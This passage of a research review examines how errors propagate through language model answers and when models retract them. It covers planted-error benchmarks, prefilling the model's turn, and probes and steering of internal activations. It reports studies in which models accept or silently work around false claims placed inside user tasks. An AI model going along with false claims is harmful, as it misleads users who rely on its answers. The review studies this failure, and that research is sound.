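The autocorrelation of 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues call weak therefore means that the error rate is about 10 percentage points higher after a false claim than after a true one. With GPT-4o's overall error rate near 9%, the two rates are roughly 18% and 8%. Their ratio is about 2.2, higher than the 1.71 that Chakrabarti treats as strong. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

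The same chain shows why clustering alone cannot explain a steady decline. If e is the error rate at one claim, the rate at the next is

e′ = P(false | previous true) + [P(false | previous false) − P(false | previous true)] × e

For Qwen3-8B this becomes e′ = 0.29 + 0.21e. Starting from 21%, the error rate would rise to 33%, then 36%, and level off at 37%. If errors spread only from one claim to the next, nearly all of the increase would come within the first few claims. But in Chakrabarti's plots for biographies, errors rise roughly in a straight line from beginning to end. Either the effect of earlier errors builds up as they accumulate, or the claims keep getting harder. The lack of longer-range autocorrelation in GPT-4o's answers favours the second explanation, at least for that model.

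### An intervention that consults a larger model

To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti changed the models' word choices as they wrote. A larger model from the same family read the same text and gave its own probability for each candidate token x. The gap between the two models is

δ(x) = log p(x) under the writing model − log p(x) under the larger model

The average of δ measures how far apart the models are overall, and its variance, which Chakrabarti calls "risk", measures how unevenly they disagree across candidates. Whenever the larger model strongly favoured a token that the writing model underrated, the software adjusted the writing model's probabilities over a span of two tokens. This reduced the variance of δ without changing its average.

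The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models, each using its best setting. In Qwen3-8B it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed about the same length, and the number of claims changed by no more than 10%, so the models did not improve by writing less. Chakrabarti chose the best settings after seeing the results and describes the reductions as an upper limit.

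The larger model may have leaked knowledge into the answers. Chakrabarti replies that a fixed average forces the adjustment to discard unusually good candidates along with unusually bad ones. This partly answers the concern, because with only two candidate words, keeping the average fixed leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the method cannot simply swap in the larger model's answer. With many candidates, however, the larger model's probabilities determine which ones lose weight, and its confidence determines when the software intervenes. The smaller model has neither kind of information when it generates text alone. Repeating the experiment with a reference model that has no more factual knowledge than the smaller model would show how much the result depends on this information.

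Even without any leak, the experiment would not show that one false claim causes another. The software intervened wherever the two models diverged sharply, an average of 16 to 48 tokens per answer. It may have prevented many separate errors rather than stopping one error from causing others.

A narrower version adjusted only the words between two consecutive false claims, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. But Chakrabarti had selected pairs in which the second claim was false without the adjustment, so the starting rate of false second claims was 100%, and almost any change to the text could have lowered it. A fairer comparison would have included a change to the wording that didn't reduce the variance.

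### Weaker warning signs on follow-on errors

If a model is less uncertain about follow-on errors, a system that uses the model's uncertainty to detect errors will miss more of them. Chakrabarti tested this with semantic entropy, a common method for detecting hallucinations. Each model answered the same prompt 25 times, and a separate language model sorted the answers by whether they supported, contradicted or did not address a given claim. A wide spread across these categories gives high entropy and marks the claim as doubtful.

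Across four Qwen3 models, entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer. There were 10,900 of these follow-on errors, compared with 2,858 first errors. Chakrabarti concludes that the model cannot detect this kind of failure.

Another possible explanation is that the 25 answers are fresh attempts at the prompt, so most of them will not contain the original mistake or any detail that depends on it. If one biography states that Agnes Thorvald attended a school in Aberdeen, nearly all the others will fall into the "does not address" category. Entropy will then be low because few answers mention the detail, even if the model's uncertainty about it is high.

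Chakrabarti also measured uncertainty token by token, which avoids this problem. In Qwen3-8B, the entropy of the next-token probabilities averaged 0.57 just before the first false claim, jumped to 1.39 at the claim's first token and then settled at 0.63. The start of a true claim may show a similar jump, so this doesn't prove that the model detected an error. But a model that has learned to abstain when uncertain would have its strongest cue at the start of the false claim, and most of that cue would be gone once the claim was written.

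### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, intervened on the early claim itself. They asked three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B) 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short and often obscure factual questions. Of the 600 responses, 128 stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The researchers dropped 17 in which the model had hedged or refused instead of committing to one wrong fact, leaving 111.

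The researchers cut each answer off at the first wrong fact, replaced that fact, and let the model continue. In one version the replacement was correct, and in another it was a different wrong fact. Two annotators checked the claims that followed without knowing which version they were reading. The researchers also asked each question again in a fresh session.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 92.5% contained a later error |
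| Correct fact inserted | 48.1% contained a later error |
| Different wrong fact inserted | 39.2% contained a later error, against 45.4% with the correct fact on the same 97 answers |
| Question asked again in a fresh session | 2 of 111 answers were correct |

Inserting the correct fact roughly halved the share of answers with later errors, but inserting another wrong fact reduced it by about as much. The small difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The continuations were about as long as the originals, so the models did not avoid errors by writing less.

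The drop from 92.5% is hard to interpret because the researchers had chosen answers in which the model built on its mistake. A new continuation would probably contain fewer errors than text selected for having them, whatever fact came first. Sadi and colleagues accept that the model may have made up some of the original errors independently of its first mistake, and that a new continuation happened to avoid them. Rewording the original wrong fact and letting the model continue would help measure the effect of this selection.

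The models almost never produced the right answer when asked directly in a fresh session, so most of these errors cannot be cases where a model could have given the right answer but didn't. With Zhang and colleagues' yes/no questions, by contrast, GPT-4 later rejected most of its own supporting claims. But in the fresh sessions, the researchers asked for the correct fact and did not ask whether the original one was wrong. The models could have corrected almost none of these errors, but they may still have been able to retract them, because a retraction needs no replacement.

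None of the 111 original answers contained a self-correction. After the substitutions, the models refused to continue 5 times when given the correct fact and 12 times when given the different wrong one. The higher count after the wrong fact could be a sign of models abandoning a false claim, but the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.065), and the main comparisons exclude these refusals.

The paper lists six departures from its original plan. The researchers' own questions had produced at most one usable error, so they switched to SimpleQA. They raised Qwen's output limit but still had to exclude 47 of its 200 responses because these never got past the reasoning stage. They also reworded the fresh-session question, changed the main statistical test for comparing the two substitutions, and based the tests on one annotator's scores, a choice they had not specified in advance. A mistake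 in the first analysis had overwritten some results, leaving only 90 of the 111 answers.

The result has other limitations. ALLaM, the smallest model, produced 72 of the 111 answers, and some annotators were also authors. The researchers acknowledge that obscure questions are the least likely to reveal a model stuck with an error it could have recognised.

### Propagation or harder claims

In the studies of GPT-4o and the Qwen3 models, accuracy declined through an answer and errors clustered. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of reliable facts. Chakrabarti instead attributes it to how a model chooses among candidates it already ranks correctly, a choice that affects everything it writes afterward. The results from Sadi and colleagues partly support both views, since their models lacked the facts and also wrote different continuations when the early claim changed.

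Only two of the experiments changed an early claim and measured what followed, and neither found that it mattered whether that claim was true. In one, making GPT-4o's opening sentence false did not lower the accuracy of the rest of the biography. In the other, replacing a wrong fact with the right one worked no better than replacing it with another wrong one. These results count against the idea that a false claim makes the rest of an answer less accurate. An error could still damage only the claims that depend on it, such as a story about a school in the wrong city.

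This narrower effect would also explain why changing the early claim mattered in one experiment but not the other. Sadi and colleagues selected answers in which later claims built on the wrong fact, while few claims depended on the altered dates of birth in the GPT-4o experiment. The selection problem may also account for some of the difference.

On this evidence, a steady decline in accuracy through a long answer is better explained by later claims being harder, with propagation adding errors over short distances. Abstention suits the first problem because a model that stops at 100 words, or omits low-confidence details, avoids its least reliable claims. Retracting a false claim could still prevent errors in sentences that would have built on it, but it would do little for the rest of the answer.

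A better test of whether errors propagate would use questions the model can answer and plant an error that the next step depends on. This is easier to do with mathematics problems than with biographies.

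## Planting an error and letting the model continue

A researcher can write the beginning of a model's answer, include a false claim in it, and let the model continue. This works because a chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, with markers showing where each turn begins. If the text ends partway through the model's turn, the model continues from there much as it would if it had written the words itself. The researcher can then count how often the model takes the false claim back.

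A planted error is a mistake the experimenter wrote into the answer, while an own error is one the model produced. Planting lets researchers give many models the same mistake and change one thing at a time, but a model might never have made that mistake itself. Few commercial systems let outsiders write in the model's turn, so most results come from open models.

### Putting a model's own wrong answers back

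Yang and Jia avoided that drawback by using errors that each model had made. They used two sets of questions. Wikidata questions ask for someone with a given profession and birthplace, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". Celebrity questions ask for the child of a lesser-known parent, such as "Name a child of Joe Jackson". Models do badly on these because they recall such facts more easily in one direction. For example, they are better at naming Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, than at naming her son.

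The researchers sampled answers from each model, then asked the model about each one separately. If it had answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's reply conflicted with what the original question required, for example by giving Chicago as the birthplace. Then they put the name back at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. The model therefore had the information to reject every wrong answer in the test.

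| Model | Wikidata recall | Wikidata precision | Celebrity recall | Celebrity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

All three models failed to retract most of these errors. When they did retract an answer, it was usually wrong, although some of the precision figures are weak evidence of this. Qwen and Olmo correctly identified so few celebrity children that their Celebrity sets each held 1,000 wrong answers and only 142 and 209 right ones, respectively. A model that retracted every answer in Olmo's set would have 83% precision. Olmo's precision was 88%, based on only 17 retractions, 15 of which were of wrong answers.

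Precision also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. Half of Llama's Wikidata answers were wrong, and it retracted 25.8% of the wrong ones and 2.8% of the right ones. If only one answer in ten were wrong and these rates stayed the same, its precision would be

(0.1 × 0.258) ÷ (0.1 × 0.258 + 0.9 × 0.028) ≈ 0.5

About half of its retractions would then withdraw a true answer.

The study defines retraction broadly. A larger Llama model judged whether each continuation admitted that the answer did not fully fit the question, and a conflicting detail was enough. For example, the judge's instructions count "Guus Hiddink, born in Melbourne, Australia (near Sydney, Australia)" as a retraction when the question asks for a football manager born in Sydney, although the model never wrote that the answer was wrong. Hiddink was born in the Netherlands, but the instructions limit the judge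 to what the model wrote.

Recall was higher in a larger model and varied widely with the wording of the question. Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53.0% of the wrong answers in its own Wikidata set. For the 8B model, changing "Name a…" to "Can you name a…?" raised recall from 25.8% to 46.1%. Asking "Which association football player was born in Naples, Italy? Just name one" lowered it to 5.8%, probably because "just name one" makes the model more likely to stop after the name. Recall measured with a single wording is therefore a poor measure of the model alone.

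### Why adding "is" helped on only one dataset

On Wikidata questions, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a full stop or ended its turn right after the name 74% of the time, which left it no chance to retract. To prevent this, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the answer began "Hillary Clinton is" and the model had to complete the sentence. Llama's recall on Wikidata rose from 25.8% to 57.4%, while its precision fell from 90.1% to 82.5%. On Celebrity, its recall hardly changed (14.8% to 14.3%).

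Yang and Jia do not explain the difference, but their figures suggest a reason. Without the added word, Llama continued past the name in about 311 of its 1,202 Wikidata answers and 327 of its 826 Celebrity answers. It retracted 172 Wikidata answers and 79 Celebrity answers. If none of the retractions came after a full stop, Llama retracted 55% of the Wikidata answers that it continued, but only 24% of the Celebrity ones. Stopping early was the main obstacle on Wikidata, whereas on Celebrity the model mostly failed to retract even when it kept writing.

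The words that usually follow "is" may explain this. A sentence that begins "Hillary Clinton is" often continues with a profession and a birthplace, and "born in Chicago" conflicts with the request for someone born in New York City. A sentence about a supposed child of Joe Jackson is more likely to continue with "an American singer", which doesn't show who the parents are. The model can name the parents when asked, but little in the sentence prompts it to do so here.

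Results from the other two models support the view that adding "is" helps only when a model would otherwise stop right after the name. On Wikidata, Qwen stopped there in 0.3% of its answers and Olmo in 5.6%, so both nearly always had a chance to retract, but they seldom did. With "is" added, recall fell from 11.2% to 9.5% for Qwen and from 13.2% to 7.3% for Olmo.

### The same error in two places

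Tsui planted errors that came from outside the model. As in the 1 + 1 example, Tsui put the same words either in the model's own turn or in the user's message.

The benchmark, called Self-Correction Bench, has three datasets:

- **SCLI5** has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "C" for the letter that comes after A.
- **GSM8K-SC** has 1,313 school-level word problems. GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each worked solution.
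- **PRM800K-SC** has 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models really made.

One PRM800K-SC problem asks how many ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table if each party sits together. The planted solution uses 60 orders for each group of five instead of 120, so its answer is 7,200 instead of 28,800.

Tsui measured how often a model reached the right final answer after the error, and defined the self-correction blind spot as

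Blind spot = 1 − (share fixed in the model's turn ÷ share fixed in the user's turn)

A model that fixes 80% of errors in the user's turn and 30% in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 30/80, or 62.5%. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that fixes 8% and 3% gets the same score. Llama-3.1-8B had similar blind spots on the two mathematics datasets, 97% on GSM8K-SC and 89% on PRM800K-SC. But the gap between its two correction rates was 63 percentage points on GSM8K-SC and 16 on PRM800K-SC, where it fixed few errors in either turn.

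Across 14 open models without a reasoning stage, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives the average share of errors the models fixed in each condition, including a third in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | User's turn | Model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
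| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout fixed 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while two Qwen3 models fixed 0.4%.

Tsui also tested two Claude models that are now several generations old. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 fixed 65.5% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC but only 42.7% of the trivial errors, even though it fixed 99.7% of the trivial errors when they appeared in the user's turn. The blind spot also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% for four open models on problems about logical deduction and object tracking.

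A model can bypass a planted step without admitting the mistake and still reach the right answer, as in Jia and Mu's experiments. These figures are therefore not retraction rates.

The two conditions differ in whether the model has to write anything, as well as in who seems to have made the error. A model must reply to a user, but it can end its own turn without adding a word, as happened after "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation. Part of the blind spot may therefore be the early stopping that Yang and Jia found in Llama.

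### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%, with no training. The models could evidently fix most of these planted errors within their own turn.

Reasoning models, which write out working before their visible answer, had small or negative blind spots. They often produced "Wait" unprompted, and QwQ-32B began 73% of its continuations on GSM8K-SC with that word. Qwen3-14B can run with or without a reasoning stage. Averaged over the three datasets, it fixed 11.7% of planted errors without reasoning, 84.3% with reasoning, and 86.8% without reasoning when Tsui added "Wait". Tsui attributes the difference partly to training on texts that contain many corrections.

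The word could work by preventing the model from stopping, by hinting that something is wrong, or both. "But" and "However" also helped, raising the share of errors fixed on GSM8K-SC to about 60%, but they too signal a change of direction. Testing a neutral word, like Yang and Jia's "is", would help show how much of the gain comes just from having to continue.

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results cannot show how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon a right answer. A model that reversed itself every time it read "Wait" could score well and still be unreliable. This risk is real, since false doubt after a correct step lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 13 points in Theron's experiment. The experimenter also supplies the word "Wait", so the result is closer to revision on request than to unprompted retraction.

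### Errors planted partway through a solution

A model has to keep writing if the planted text breaks off before the problem is solved. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven open models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered the text, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and each model continued from the altered version of its own text. In a second condition, all seven models continued from altered text that a different model had started.

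These are the shares of GSM8K problems that six of the models solved:

| Model | No error planted | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

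The smaller models rarely recovered even though they had to keep writing, so early stopping cannot be the only reason models leave errors in place. The larger models recovered more often, and some of their corrections were explicit. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. One sentence later, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that "the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate", then recalculated.

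The Llama example also shows why these errors may be easier to catch than false claims about the world. The correct figure was in the question, a few lines above the mistake, whereas a model usually has to recall a fact such as someone's birthplace.

Planted text may also be unlike anything the model would write. For most of the models, it made little difference who had written the opening, but QwQ's success rate fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when the opening came from another model. Silver and colleagues found that the unfamiliar style kept QwQ from starting its usual self-checking. A test that used only the other model's text would have badly underestimated QwQ.

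The comparison covers the text around the error but not the error itself, because Llama 3.1 405B made the alterations in both conditions. Silver and colleagues warn that such alterations may be artificially easy to spot. They suggest planting wrong continuations that the model gives a high probability, which would be closer to the mistakes it makes in normal use.

Some models can also recognise text they did not write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted preferences that models did not hold and found that some could identify the insertion when asked, rarely mentioned it otherwise, and sometimes returned to their usual answer. If the same happens with planted factual errors, some apparent retractions may be reactions to the inserted text and would not occur after the model's own errors.

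### False statements in the user's message

Tsui's measure uses errors in the user's turn as the baseline for what a model can fix. Other studies show that this baseline depends heavily on how the error appears. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tested 18 models on 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Its 4,820 items are the original questions, the same questions with a true piece of background added to the prompt, and 3,900 versions with a false one.

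The benchmark sorts responses by whether the model complied with the false statement by accepting it, avoided it by working around it, or explicitly corrected it. Averaged across the 18 models, about 40% of responses complied, 45% avoided the statement and 15% corrected it.

| Model | Complied | Avoided | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 19.6% | 78.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 55.2% | 3.7% |
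| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.3% | 34.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.2% | 27.7% | 39.1% |

A false background statement lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points compared with a true one. Qwen3-235B corrected the false statement in 39.1% of its responses, but only 24.9% of its responses both corrected the statement and gave the right answer.

These correction rates are far below those in Tsui's Self-Correction Bench, where models fixed 62% to 91% of errors in the user's turn. Scoring accounts for some of the difference, because PHRBENCH requires an explicit correction and Self-Correction Bench counts right answers. The form of the request probably matters too. In Self-Correction Bench, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer to it, so the model has little to do except deal with that answer. In PHRBENCH, the false statement is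 background to another question.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested the effect of the request directly by presenting 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside routine tasks. The models corrected between 80% and 99% of the claims presented alone. Inside a task, they went along with between 19% and 90% of the claims they had previously corrected, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they were presented alone and 10.0% inside a task.

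The tasks in that experiment included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so models sometimes said nothing about the false claim because they were following that instruction. Chen and colleagues also wrote up to ten task versions of each claim and report how many attempts it took to make a model comply. They may have counted a model as failing if it complied even once, in which case the rates overstate how often it would comply with a single request.

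Models thus leave many false claims uncorrected even when someone else made them. The 64.5% blind spot comes from comparing errors in a model's own turn with errors in a user's message that contains little else, which makes them easier to catch. If the same error were a passing remark in a long request, models would probably correct it less often in the user's turn, and the measured blind spot would shrink even though the models were no better at correcting themselves.

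### Own errors are much harder to catch

The most important limit on these results comes from Tsui's test of real errors, which three small models had made in their own answers and left uncorrected. Tsui showed these errors to the same models as if a user had written them, and the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8%. For two of the models, the table compares these rates with those for planted errors that were also in the user's turn.

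| Type of error | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by GPT-4.1 in school-level problems | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Taken from language models' solutions to harder problems | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| The model's own, mathematics | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| The model's own, factual | 10.8% | 5.3% |

Qwen fixed nearly 90% of the errors that GPT-4.1 had planted in school-level problems, but only about 6% of its own errors in mathematics. Harder problems explain some of this gap, since the tests of models' own errors included olympiad-level mathematics. With those problems excluded, both models still fixed only about 12% of their own errors.

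The blind-spot formula does not work for models' own errors. Tsui selected errors the models had left uncorrected, so the share fixed in the model's turn is zero by definition, and the formula would give a blind spot of 100% however few errors the model could fix in the user's turn. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a property of the controlled experiment, not as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use.

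The 4.3% to 10.8% is a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model knows enough to catch. A model that recognised a mistake but couldn't reach the right answer would not count as having fixed it. A model might also recognise more errors when asked directly about a single claim, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, than when shown a whole solution in a user's message.

Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model could contradict, so their recall figures exclude errors that came from missing knowledge. The share of all errors that a model retracts also depends on how many it can recognise. If a model can recognise 10% of its errors and retracts a quarter of those, it retracts 2.5% of all its errors. Making it retract every error it recognises would raise that to 10%. To avoid the remaining 90%, the model would need to know more or abstain before making the claim. If it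 can recognise 80% of its errors, as might be true of simple factual slips, the same change would raise the total from 20% to 80%.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* describes an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the strongest of three models corrected the smallest share of its mistakes. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of a set of mathematics problems and corrected 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7%. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku each solved about two thirds of the problems and corrected more than a quarter of their errors. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it does make are harder to fix.

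The evidence for the paradox is thin, since DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 with three more corrections. The prompt also told each model to verify its solution and correct any errors, so the experiment did not measure unprompted retraction. When researchers plant errors of similar difficulty, larger models generally recover more often, and Llama-3.1-70B retracted about twice the share of its recognisable errors that the 8B model did. These results are compatible with the paradox, because a stronger model could act on more of the errors it recognises while a larger share of its remaining errors are ones it cannot recognise.

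## Looking inside the model at the moment of error

Yang and Jia limited their tests to wrong answers that a model could contradict in a separate exchange, yet Llama-3.1-8B retracted only about a quarter of them on Wikidata questions. The model's internal state may have represented the mistake without leading to a retraction, or it may not have represented the mistake. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the computations that produced it.

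### Probes, steering and patching

A transformer processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. The activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. In the biography of Agnes Thorvald, the activations at the last token of "Aberdeen" are therefore the model's state just after it writes the wrong birthplace.

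A **probe** is a small classifier that reads one property off these numbers. Researchers collect examples with known labels, such as right and wrong answers, record the activations at the same point in each, and fit a set of weights w and a constant b:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with the property above a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

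A probe finds only a correlation. **Steering** tests for a cause by changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers average the activations over examples with a property and subtract the average over examples without it. The difference is a direction v, which they add or subtract with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h ± αv

Patching helps researchers find which part of the model an effect passes through. They run the model with and without steering, copy what one component computed in the steered run into the unsteered run, and measure how much of the change in behaviour this reproduces. The component is often part of attention, which lets a token use information from earlier ones. Attention weights set how much each earlier token counts, and value vectors contain the information taken from that token.

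### Internal belief predicts retraction better than correctness

Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 short answers to trivia and science questions. Half were right, and the other half were wrong answers that GPT-4-turbo made up. None of the examples involved retraction. Yang and Jia call the probe's output the model's "internal belief", but it measures only whether the activations look more like those after right answers or those after wrong ones.

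In the paper's own test, the probes were poor at separating the models' right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. After most errors that a model did not retract, its activations resembled those that follow a right answer. So on these questions, a model that fails to retract an error has usually not detected it, even though it can supply the contradicting fact in another exchange.

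Uncertainty does not explain retraction nearly as well. Three uncertainty measures, including the entropy of the answer's tokens and how often repeated samples agreed, predicted Llama's retractions with AUROCs between 0.505 and 0.533. A model can be uncertain when choosing a name and still treat it as correct after writing it.

It is less clear whether the probe measures what the model has stored as true. The wrong answers in the probe's training data came from another model, so the probe may have learned to recognise answers that the model it reads would not give. It would then classify that model's own errors as correct because the model produced them. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this explanation in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They showed Google's Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct.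 It judged 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones to be correct. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not given, even plausible ones.

### Steering makes a model retract true answers too

To test whether belief affects retraction, Yang and Jia steered the activations at the last token of each answer and let the model continue. Steering towards "incorrect" made all three of their models retract more than 70% of the time, and steering towards "correct" nearly eliminated retraction. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikidata questions. The share of right answers that the model retracted is calculated from the published figures.

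| Steering | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Precision | Stops right after the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 2.8% | 90.1% | 74.1% |
| Towards "incorrect" | 92.7% | 87% | 51.6% | 0.2% |
| Towards "correct" | 0.7% | 0% | 100% | 98.7% |

Half the answers in this set were wrong, so retracting at random would give a precision of 50%, and the steered model barely beat that. On the Celebrity questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B kept a precision above 80% under the same steering, but only because their sets contained so few right answers.

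The experiment is good evidence that this direction can cause retraction. The steering does not help the model identify which answers to retract, since the researchers apply it to every answer in the same way.

A more selective version did better. It used a second probe, trained on right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, to judge each answer, and then steered towards "incorrect" or "correct" accordingly. Llama's recall rose to 74.2%, with a precision of 80.5%. Its activations therefore contained usable information about which answers were wrong, although the belief probe had mostly missed it. However, the second probe may have had an easier task than judging correctness. The models gave so few right answers that Yang and Jia added correct names from their answer key, so the probe could have learned partly to distinguish the models' own answers from the added ones.

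The belief direction also had some effect in mathematics. The researchers took 188 school-level problems that Llama had got wrong and steered the model at the first mistake and the nine tokens before it. Steering towards "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 37.8% of cases. In one, the model wrote that the remaining 60% of a file still had to be downloaded, then added that the download had to restart from the beginning. Steering towards "correct" also led to the right answer in 17.6% of cases. Every unsteered solution was wrong, so any disturbance could only raise the number of right answers. The difference of about 20 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the specific effect of steering towards "incorrect".

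### How belief changes the next words

Part of the effect comes from whether the model stops after giving the name. As the table shows, steering towards "incorrect" almost always made Llama keep writing, often adding a birthplace or profession that could conflict with the question.

Steering does more than change whether the model stops after the name. When Yang and Jia added "is" after the name to make the model continue, steering towards "incorrect" still raised recall on Wikidata from 57.4% to 97.2%, and steering towards "correct" lowered it to 32.1%.

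They used patching to trace how the change at the name reaches later words. The steered model attended slightly more to the name, but copying its attention weights into the unsteered model raised recall only from 57.4% to 59.4%. Copying the value vectors raised it to 97.8%, as much as full steering did. Belief seems to work mainly by changing the information later tokens receive from "Hillary Clinton", and much less by changing how much they attend to it.

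The comparison somewhat favours the value vectors, because the researchers copied them at every layer but copied attention weights from only 48 heads. Copying the value vectors also produced only part of the effect of full steering. On Celebrity questions, it raised recall from 14.3% to 55.7%, while full steering raised it to 82.3%.

### A direction for whose turn it is

Tsui's paired errors allow a different contrast. The same wrong statement appears in the model's turn and in the user's message, so the difference in activations should reflect who seems to be speaking. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error and averaged the differences:

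d = average of (h in the model's turn − h in the user's turn)

Tsui calls this the conversational-role direction. Versions calculated from different datasets pointed in similar directions, so the direction does not depend on the content of one kind of problem.

Tsui subtracted this direction at layer 13 while the model processed an error in its own turn, which moved the activations towards the state they would have had if a user had made the mistake. Raising the steering strength from 1 to 3 led Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to fix more of the errors. Steering with a random direction of the same size generally left the correction rate about the same, and steering the opposite way generally left it unchanged or lowered it. The direction came from school-level mathematics problems but also worked on the trivial questions and the harder problems, except that it had no clear effect on Qwen for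 the trivial questions, where Qwen already fixed most of the errors.

Steering at a strength of 5 was too much and lowered Llama's success rate on the trivial questions from 48.6% to 27.3%. Llama also occasionally wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own text had been a user's message.

Every item in the experiment contained an error, as in the benchmark itself, so the results cannot show whether the steered models would also "correct" right answers. Belief steering did cause this problem, so role steering needs the same check.

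Adding "Wait" after an error also helps, but Tsui found that it barely shifts the model along the same direction. The shift at layer 13 was equivalent to a steering strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, while steering used strengths of 1 to 3. Tsui suggests that models have learned from their training text that a word like "Wait" tends to come before rechecking.

The design of a transformer also makes it likely that "Wait" works by a separate route. Tsui steered the activations at the error, but a word added after the error can change activations only from its own position onwards. "Wait" might still affect how the model represents the speaker at other layers, which a measurement at layer 13 would miss.

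### Do the two accounts compete?

A model may leave its error in place because its activations represent the error as correct, or because the error is in its own turn, where it rarely checks for mistakes. The first explanation is based on experiments by Yang and Jia, who varied whether the answer was right but kept the speaker the same. The second is based on experiments by Tsui, who attributed the same error to different speakers.

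Role and belief could be parts of one mechanism. Moving an error into the user's message might lower the model's internal belief in it, and the lower belief might then trigger the correction. Running the belief probe on Tsui's paired errors would test this, but neither paper reports doing so. If the probe gave "1 + 1 is 3" a low score in both turns, but the model corrected it only in the user's, disbelief would not be enough to produce a retraction. If the score dropped only in the user's turn, role would be affecting correction by changing belief.

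For now, the two accounts are better read as explanations of different errors. Tsui planted mistakes that the models would seldom make and could easily recognise, so the models may have simply failed to check for them. Yang and Jia used names that the models had chosen themselves, and the activations mostly showed no sign of a mistake. Changing the apparent speaker also made little difference to errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's turn, the models fixed at most 10.8% of them. The belief account therefore seems closer to what happens when a model hallucinates in ordinary use.

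### Detecting false names as the model writes them

Both accounts come from short answers and mathematics problems. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find false names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 used web search to label each detail as supported or not, and the probes learned to score every token. Each detail gets the score of its highest-scoring token, because often only one part is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

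For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on open-ended factual questions. Adding small trainable adjustments to the model raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers, reached 0.71. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), a nonlinear probe outperformed linear ones at the same task.

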